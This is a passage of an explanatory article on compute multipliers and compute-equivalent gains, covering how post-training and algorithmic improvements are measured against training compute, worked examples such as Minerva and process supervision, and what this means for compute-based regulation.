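# Compute multipliers: how post-training raises a model's capability, and how developers and regulators account for it

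## What a compute multiplier is

A compute multiplier expresses an improvement to an AI model as the factor by which the developer would have had to increase the model's training computation, changing nothing else, to get the same improvement. If a new technique raises a model's test score as much as training with five times the computation would have, the technique has a multiplier of five. This lets developers compare very different kinds of improvement, such as redesigning the network and giving a finished model a web browser. The multiplier also matters for oversight, because company policies and laws often use training computation to identify the models that need closer attention.

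### Training compute

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a simple estimate gives the total for N parameters and D training tokens:

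C ≈ 6 × N × D

About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model processes a token. The other four or so occur when the training procedure calculates how each parameter should change. Researchers still use this estimate, which *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

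Training a model with 13 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reach this figure for one of the LLaMA models and put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 3 × 10²³. For GPT-4, they could only cite a common outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵.

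Developers do this training in stages. In pre-training, traditionally by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large general dataset. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. Davidson and colleagues use a wider term, post-training enhancement, for anything applied after pre-training that improves performance. Examples include a better prompt and a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

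The balance between pre-training and post-training has shifted. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes pre-training as the main thing companies scaled up from 2020 to 2023, and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning as a new focus from 2024. When he wrote, all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Companies were already working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training was therefore cheap partly because companies had only begun to scale it up.

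### Benchmarks and scaling laws

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are hard to compare, even when they share a unit. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Both are rises of five points, but the first removes nearly all the remaining errors and the second removes less than half. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is even harder, since nobody can say how ten points in mathematics compare with ten points in general knowledge.

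Training compute offers a common unit because performance depends on it so regularly. During pre-training, researchers mostly track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Such a curve is a scaling law, and a usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set E at 1.9 for their language models and fit a power law to the rest. Benchmark scores follow compute less neatly. Amodei's illustration has a model that cost 1 million dollars solving 20% of important coding tasks, one that cost 10 million solving 40%, and one that cost 100 million solving 60%. The numbers are made up, but the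 pattern, in which each further step costs ten times as much as the last, is the one to keep in mind.

### The multiplier and effective compute

Suppose that developers train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then find a technique that improves it as much as a fivefold increase in training would have. The multiplier is 5, and the improved model performs like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That larger number is its effective compute:

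effective compute = physical training compute × multiplier

The physical compute has not changed. Effective compute is always relative to a baseline method, because it is the amount of compute the old method would have needed.

The scaling law gives a formula for the multiplier. Suppose a new training method lowers the constant A to B and leaves E and α unchanged. The old method needs m times the compute to match it, where A × (mC)^(−α) = B × C^(−α), so m = (A/B)^(1/α). The compute C cancels out, so the multiplier is the same for small and large models. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the new method shifts the whole curve to the left. Multipliers can look large because of the exponent 1/α. If α were 0.05, a technique that cut the removable part of the loss by 5% would have a multiplier of about 2.8. A high multiplier may come from a strong technique or from a task on which extra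 training barely helps, as Davidson and colleagues warn.

If the new method also changes α, the multiplier depends on C. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target loss and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Saying that transformers are worth some number of times more compute is therefore incomplete without the scale.

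Unless the curves are parallel, the multiplier also depends on how the gap between them is measured. If a plain model gains 10 benchmark points with each tenfold increase in compute, an enhanced model gains 15, and the two score the same at 10²³ FLOP, then the enhanced model is 10 points ahead at 10²⁵ FLOP. The plain model would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match that score, which gives a multiplier of 10. But the enhanced model could match the plain model's score at 10²⁵ FLOP with only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives a multiplier of about 4.6. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid and use the first, which counts the extra compute the plain model would need.

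Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance. The estimate is based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has large error bars, and the compute figures for those models are themselves guesses.

### Two uses of the term

Researchers apply the idea to two different situations, and mixing them up causes trouble.

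A training-efficiency multiplier compares how much compute two ways of training a model from scratch need to reach the same result. Machine-learning papers usually use "compute multiplier" in this sense. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a change to the way a language model encodes the positions of words, and reports the benefit as the extra compute that the standard encoding would need to reach the same loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does the same for optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters. In both cases the researchers train models at several sizes, plot a curve of loss against compute for each method, and compare the compute at which the two curves reach the same loss. The sizes in the *LeRoPE* experiments are a factor of ten or more apart in compute, and straight-line interpolation across such gaps overestimates the multiplier.

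A post-training multiplier applies to a model whose pre-training compute has already been used, so the gain can only take the form of better performance. Davidson and colleagues call the measured quantity the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Each CEG value is specific to one technique, one benchmark and one model scale.

Most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on a small transformer were worth less than 2×, while most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed came out above 5×, and many above 20×. These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that post-training is more effective overall. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on general text, while the CEGs mostly come from benchmarks that a technique's inventors chose to demonstrate it. More pre-training helps with nearly every task, but a post-training technique can be narrower, as when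 learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. The model in the example above, with 10²⁵ FLOP of training and a fivefold technique, matches a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model on the tasks where the gain was measured, but may not match it on others.

### "Without additional training compute"

Writers often describe post-training gains as coming without additional training compute. This is true of prompts and scaffolds, which don't change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning does use some additional training compute, though usually very little.

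Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training. Researchers made Orca by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model, like the one in the worked example, on 6 million sample answers that they ran through four times. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, as Davidson and colleagues assume, the formula gives about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A second estimate, from the reported chip time, gives 2.2 × 10²¹. Both are between 2% and 3% of the 8 × 10²² FLOP that pre-training took, which is a higher share than usual. Fine-tuning in the survey typically took less than 1% of pre-training compute, sometimes less than 0.01%, and at most about 10%.

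These percentages don't count all the resources used. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote Orca's sample answers, but the count for Orca includes none of the compute that went into them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the usual practice is to count only the smaller model's compute, which makes learning from a larger model look like a big gain in efficiency. The idea of effective compute only partly applies here, because a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can use it to teach a smaller model with little compute, but this does not produce a more capable model at 10²⁵. The percentages also exclude human labour and inference compute, the operations a trained model uses to produce its answers. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning adds no training compute but can increase the compute needed for each answer up to tenfold.

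### Where the idea came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used the term *algorithmic efficiency* rather than "compute multiplier". Their baseline was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. To hold performance constant, they trained later designs until each reached AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark (79.1%, allowing five guesses per image), then counted the operations used. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The size of the gain depends partly on where in AlexNet's training one stops counting. AlexNet was within a fraction of a point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30×.

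The same paper contains an early definition of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown asked readers to imagine "scaling up" the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data but no better algorithms, until they reached the abilities of 2018. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those years, and each operation did about 25 times as much by the AlexNet measure, so they multiplied the two and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason, since it applies a result about image classifiers to games and language.

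In 2023, Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to finished models as well as training methods, and called the measure compute-equivalent gain. Meanwhile, researchers began measuring training efficiency in language models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

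Amodei's essay of January 2025 uses the term "compute multiplier", abbreviated to CM. He was responding to the claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had matched American models at a tiny fraction of their cost, and he argued that most of the saving was the ordinary yearly improvement. In his example, a developer with a 2× multiplier can reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of 2×, and once in a while a very large one of about 10×. He counts in dollars, so a better generation of chips is also a multiplier, although it leaves the number of operations unchanged. He treats the new reinforcement learning separately, as a change in what companies scale, so his CMs fall under training efficiency. He quotes a rate of 1.68× a year from his team's 2020 paper, which is Hernandez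 and Brown's 16-month doubling in annual form, and he guessed that the rate for 2025 was about 4×.

### What a count of operations misses

If the developer of the 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example fine-tunes it using 1% of the original training compute, the count rises to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding a scaffold does not change the count. A rule that applied from, for example, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover the model before or after these changes, even though on some tasks it now performs like a model trained with compute well above that threshold.

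More efficient training opens a similar gap. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A regulator could account for this before release by testing the model or by lowering the compute threshold over the years, but post-training gains can come after release and from people other than the developer.

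That is mostly a matter of cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about 50 million dollars, which few organisations can afford. One per cent of that is 500,000 dollars, and 0.01% is 5,000 dollars. A government that monitored large collections of AI chips might find every frontier training run but have no record of the fine-tuning and scaffolding that followed. Davidson and colleagues therefore want oversight to cover post-training enhancements and deployment as well as training runs.

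## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

Davidson and colleagues calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C when it has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
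4. Divide C′ by C.

All the models should come from the same family and be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers chose the numbers of parameters and training tokens that give the best result for the compute. If a model's parameters and training tokens are badly balanced, some of its compute is wasted, and the ratio partly measures that waste.

Step 3 is the hard one because a plain model that scores exactly p* rarely exists, and training one could cost several times as much as the original. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used scores published by other researchers, often for only two or three model sizes. They found C′ either by comparing a small enhanced model directly with a large plain one or by fitting a curve to the plain models' scores and reading C′ off it.

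### Direct comparison

If a small enhanced model beats a larger plain model, the CEG is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's. The larger model did not reach p*, so C′ must be higher than its compute, provided that scores rise with compute. When every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters, because C ≈ 6 × N × D. If the small model falls just short of the large one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a lower bound.

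This shortcut needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but the bound can't exceed the spread of the available models. In the survey, both verification (a second model picks the best of 100 answers) and few-shot prompting (the prompt includes solved examples) have a CEG above 26 on one benchmark. Both figures come from GPT-3 models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 26, so they don't show that the two techniques are equally strong.

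### The log-linear formula

A fitted curve can go beyond the largest plain model. The simplest choice is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, where the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute:

P(C) = a + b × log₁₀ C

If the enhancement adds Δ points at compute C, a plain model has to gain the same Δ points from extra training:

Δ = P(C′) − P(C) = b × log₁₀(C′/C)

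CEG = C′/C = 10^(Δ/b)

With b = 10, a gain of 10 points has a CEG of 10 and a gain of 20 points has a CEG of 100. Both the gain and the slope are in the exponent, so a small error in either can change the CEG a lot. Davidson and colleagues advise using a fitted curve only when there are plain models at three or more scales and the curve fits them well, though they didn't always have that much data themselves.

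### A worked case: process supervision

A language model solves more problems if it writes many solutions and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training the verifier. With outcome supervision, the verifier learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a good example. With process supervision, it learns from labels on each step of the reasoning. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To score a new solution, this verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities.

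The researchers fine-tuned their large models from GPT-4, and pre-trained their small ones with roughly 200 times less compute. Davidson and colleagues read the scores off the paper's graphs. On MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, outcome supervision reached 52% with the small models and 72% with the large ones, and process supervision added about 8 points. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, then

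b = 20 / log₁₀ 200 ≈ 8.7 points per tenfold increase

CEG = 10^(8/8.7) = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The answer depends heavily on the 20. The same 8-point gain would have these values with other slopes:

| Points added by 200× compute | Points per tenfold increase | CEG of an 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 6.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 69 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4,800 |

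An error in the gain also changes the CEG. At the original slope, a gain of 6 points would give a CEG of 4.9, and a gain of 10 points would give 14.

Two scores are enough to draw a line, but not to tell whether the relationship is linear. These two scores are also hard to compare because the verifiers learned from different labels. The large outcome-supervised verifier learned from automatic checks of final answers. Davidson and colleagues' baseline, the best small outcome-supervised verifier, learned from the large process-supervised verifier's judgements, and Lightman and colleagues found that training on these judgements worked noticeably better. With equally good labels, the large model would probably have scored above 72%, which would make the slope steeper and the CEG lower.

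The small process-supervised verifier also got its labels from the large verifier, because human labels were too expensive for so many experiments. The technique with a CEG of 8 therefore relied, in this experiment, on a teacher with 200 times as much pre-training compute.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. With the large models, process supervision's advantage grew as the verifier had more solutions to choose from. On recent exam questions, it ranged from 4 percentage points on the AMC, an American mathematics competition, to 18 on AP Calculus, though the AP Calculus gap amounts to only eight questions. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues found hardly any difference on grade-school mathematics, which would put the CEG there near 1.

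### Where the formula breaks down: Minerva

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of Google's general language model PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The researchers cleaned this text in a way that kept the mathematical notation, which standard cleaning often removes. Google had trained versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each on 780 billion tokens.

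On MATH, the three plain PaLM models scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8%, while the smallest Minerva scored 14.1%. It beat a plain model with 67 times as many parameters, so the direct comparison gives a CEG above 67. This bound is slightly too high because it uses rounded model sizes and leaves out fine-tuning. The smallest Minerva had 8.63 billion parameters and saw another 164 billion tokens in fine-tuning, a fifth as many as in pre-training. Correcting for both lowers the bound to about 52.

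The log-linear formula gives much larger numbers. Between the smallest PaLM and the largest, the score rose by 7.3 points for 67 times the compute, or 4.0 points per tenfold increase. The small Minerva scored 12.6 points more than the small PaLM, so its CEG is 10^(12.6/4.0), or about 1,400. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to all three PaLM models and got 1,700. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem 256 times and submits the most common answer. This raised the small Minerva's score to 25.4%, for which the fitted line gives a CEG of 1,200,000.

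Taken literally, that means plain PaLM would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to solve a quarter of the problems, over 2,000 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high, and their summary lists only "> 2000" for the two hardest benchmarks. The line is extrapolated far beyond the data, since no plain model scored above 8.8%. The slope was also rising, from 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two models to 4.7 between the last two. If the later slope continued beyond PaLM 540B, the two CEGs would be about 920 and 240,000.

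Minerva's results on other benchmarks show where the large numbers come from. In this table, each slope is calculated from the smallest and largest PaLM models, and each gain is the smallest Minerva's improvement over the smallest PaLM, without voting.

| Benchmark | Plain PaLM scores (8B, 62B, 540B) | Points per tenfold increase | Minerva's gain in points | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with majority voting |
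|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5%, 4.4%, 8.8% | 4.0 | 12.6 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science) | 1.5%, 5.9%, 7.1% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 4.1%, 33.0%, 56.5% | 28.6 | 12.1 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 22.0%, 39.1%, 58.7% | 20.1 | 13.6 | 5 | 12 |

Fine-tuning added about 12 points on both MATH and GSM8k, but Davidson and colleagues report a CEG of 1,700 for MATH and 5 for GSM8k. (The slope and gain in the table would give only 2.6 for GSM8k.) The CEGs differ almost entirely because the plain models improved seven times faster with compute on GSM8k than on MATH.

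### Sources of error

Flat baselines like the one on MATH are common on hard benchmarks. Weak models fail almost every problem, so scores stay near zero until models become good enough, then climb faster. A line fitted to the flat part therefore underestimates what more compute would do. The formula divides by zero if the larger plain model scores the same as the smaller one, and it gives a meaningless result if the larger model scores lower. On one dataset, a plain model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion. Davidson and colleagues got a CEG of 0.05 there for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Taken literally, that would mean the prompt was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 20.

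PaLM has another problem, which is that its largest version was not compute-optimal. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that developers should increase parameters and tokens together, and a common reading of their result is about 20 tokens per parameter. Google had followed something closer to an older rule from Kaplan and colleagues, and PaLM 540B had only 1.44 tokens per parameter. The loss formula from the Chinchilla work, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, shows how much this cost:

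L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For PaLM 540B's parameters and tokens, this formula gives a loss that a well-balanced model could reach with about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Google used 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 3.7 times as much. By the same formula, PaLM 8B was close to optimal. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI found that the Chinchilla rule gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4× at PaLM's scale but only 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

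The smallest and largest PaLM are therefore only about 17 times apart in well-spent compute, and Minerva's "above 67" becomes "above 17". The log-linear estimates fall further. The line through the smallest and largest PaLM gave about 1,400 for fine-tuning and 970,000 with voting, and after the correction it gives about 140 and 11,000. The correction assumes that plain models with the same loss would get the same MATH score, which may not hold exactly. Still, a large part of Minerva's CEG appears to come from a fault in PaLM 540B.

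Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they recalculated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting. It was 9 or more on several tasks with PaLM, but between 1.2 and 2 with newer and probably better-balanced models on the seven datasets where the calculation worked. Those datasets also contained less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so PaLM's undertraining explains only part of the drop.

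Two of the survey's estimates compare models from different families. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's answers, roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, which gives a CEG of about 10. Differences in the models' design and training data could account for part of the result. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, so it wasn't a plain model.

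The inventors of a technique usually choose its benchmarks, and they have more reason to include a larger model without the technique when the comparison favors their work. In the survey, InstructGPT's CEG is above 3,900 for human preference, which its training directly rewarded, but it shows no gain on many language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern in training methods, where papers that introduce a method report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. The gains in the introductory papers are also larger than those Gundlach and colleagues found in their own experiments.

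Some tasks, such as running a chemistry experiment or browsing the web, have no C′ because a language model without tools can't do them, however much it is trained. Dividing the compute of a large plain model by that of a small agent would give a meaningless number. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues leave out the CEG for several scaffolds. They suggest comparing one agent with another instead, although they found little data for doing so. The CEG is therefore least useful where post-training gives a model an entirely new ability.

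### Compute needed and compute saved

Even with perfect data, a CEG holds only at the scale of the original experiment, and Davidson and colleagues don't extend their estimates to larger models. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, so a CEG measured on a small model could be too low for a frontier model. A technique that fixes a weakness found only in smaller models would lose value with scale.

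When a gain depends on scale, the extra compute the old method needs and the compute the new method saves are different multiples. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single multiplier with a function, f(C), the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed. A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with C/f(C).

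The same function gives the extra compute needed. If developers use the new method with compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C′ to match it. By the definition of f, C′/f(C′) = C, so the old method needs C′/C = f(C′) times as much compute. The saving at the original scale is f(C), so the two factors are equal only if f is constant.

In the earlier example, where the two methods gain 10 and 15 points per tenfold increase in compute and score the same at 10²³ FLOP, f(C) = (C/10²³)^(1/3). The saving of 4.6 is f(10²⁵), and the multiplier of 10 is f(10²⁶).

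### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Epoch AI that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, replaced one newer component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Using an older activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, multiplied the compute needed by 1.17. Using an older way of encoding word positions multiplied it by 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, back to its older position multiplied it by 1.87. Different schedules for changing the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

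These gains did not multiply. If they had, reversing four changes together would have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured increase was a factor of 1.33. Across everything Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move from the older LSTM network to the transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They suggest that an old component works badly inside a modern model, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each.

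That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the largest having 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer with 2017-style components: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
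- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponents of the two transformers are close, so the changes made since 2017 give about the same gain at any scale the experiments covered. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting its curve equal to the modern transformer's makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. That fits the earlier figures of 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as to reach the higher one. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the definition. At the compute budget where a transformer needs only 1/29 of the compute to match an LSTM, an LSTM would need roughly 110 times the budget to match a transformer trained with all of it.

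The other gain they found to depend on scale comes from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. They estimate it at nearly 10× for 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is well above Epoch AI's figures because they assume that developers would have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, while PaLM's developers didn't follow it quite that closely.

Extending all the curves to the largest models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360×. The figure in the first version of the paper was 6,930×. In both versions, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain.

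The total is very uncertain, because the largest transformer in the experiments used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and frontier models use at least a million times more. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers at scale but have done little of this work for LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large that advantage is at the frontier.

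If f does grow, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network handles each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, only because the models are getting larger, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at about 2×.

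*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and treats better algorithms as raising the whole line by the same amount. Its appendix acknowledges that better algorithms might instead make the line steeper, in which case no single multiplier would hold at every scale, but leaves measuring this to future work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gundlach and colleagues' evidence of a bias towards large scale as conclusive, which is too strong for experiments on such small models. As another reason for the bias, it suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models partly reflect where researchers directed their effort, and a field with a fixed supply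 of compute might have found more gains in small models.

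## Gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training changes a model by the same procedure as pre-training. The model processes an example, the training software calculates the loss L, and calculus gives the effect that a small change in each parameter w would have on it. The software then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

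The learning rate, η, sets the step size. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good responses, and the loss is high when the model gives those responses a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own responses, and the software raises or lowers their probability according to their scores.

A small amount of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can have a large effect because a pre-trained model often fails to use what it has learned. It predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. The first few tokens largely determine which it produces, so a small shift in their probabilities can change the whole response. Every prompt also passes through the same parameters, so a shift learned from a few thousand examples affects prompts outside that set.

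Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes most post-training as drawing out behaviour the model already learned in pre-training. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose developers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. An earlier paper, LIMA, went further and argued that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training, so a small set of examples is enough to teach them how to talk to users. Interconnects agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but notes that gains on chat benchmarks don't always carry over to harder tasks. In mathematics, researchers still saw improvement with as many as 14.3 million fine-tuning examples, although most of the gain came early.

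### Three estimates from 2023

The CEGs that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023 come from a time when post-training was small. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3, shows how small. It combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People wrote about 13,000 example responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People compared several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer.
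3. The model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the training compute by counting tokens. Sixteen passes through the written examples come to about 430 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pre-training. The reinforcement learning covered 256,000 answers and about 520 million tokens, another 0.17%, and training the reward model added almost nothing. The total is roughly 0.3%. That figure assumes that every example was as long as the model could process, which makes it too high, but it also omits the compute for generating and scoring the answers.

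InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 3,900 on human preference is the product of two gains. Supervised fine-tuning improved a well-prompted GPT-3 more than making it 30 times as large did, and reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model more than making it 130 times as large did. Multiplying the two gains assumes that extra size helps a fine-tuned model as much as it helps a plain one. On one benchmark for truthful answers and two for summaries, the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, which implies a CEG above 130. On many other benchmarks, the same training brought little or no gain. Its CEG therefore ranged from about 1 to several thousand, depending on how closely the test matched what OpenAI had trained for.

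Orca learned from two stronger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instead of from people. Both were prompted to explain their reasoning in detail, so Orca learned to imitate their explanations as well as their answers. Fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's pre-training and gave a CEG of about 10 on two collections of exam questions and reasoning tasks. A student model may match its teacher only on the kinds of task in the training data, though Davidson and colleagues thought Orca was remarkably general.

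A model can also learn from its own outputs if something else can check them. Haluptzok and colleagues (2022) had language models write programming puzzles and then attempt them. A Python interpreter ran each solution, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. Training on a million of these puzzles took about 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of pre-training. It improved the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, more than switching to a model 22 times larger did, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 22. The baseline model had not been fine-tuned for code, and a stronger baseline would have given a smaller figure.

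The interpreter accounts for much of the benefit. In a separate experiment, a small model solved 7.5% of the puzzles before it was trained on a larger model's solutions. Training on all the solutions raised its score to 21.5%, while training on only those that passed the interpreter's check raised it to 38.2%. For tasks an interpreter can't check, such as answering general questions, researchers have had some success choosing the training answers by majority vote.

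### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reasoning models come from applying the same idea on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No person has to label anything, and the model may reach the answer by any method.

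One widely used method, GRPO, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If r is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. The software raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

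OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. Scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, so an S-shaped curve is more realistic than the straight lines of the 2023 estimates. Near the top, however, a small gain in score still corresponds to a large and uncertain gain in compute.

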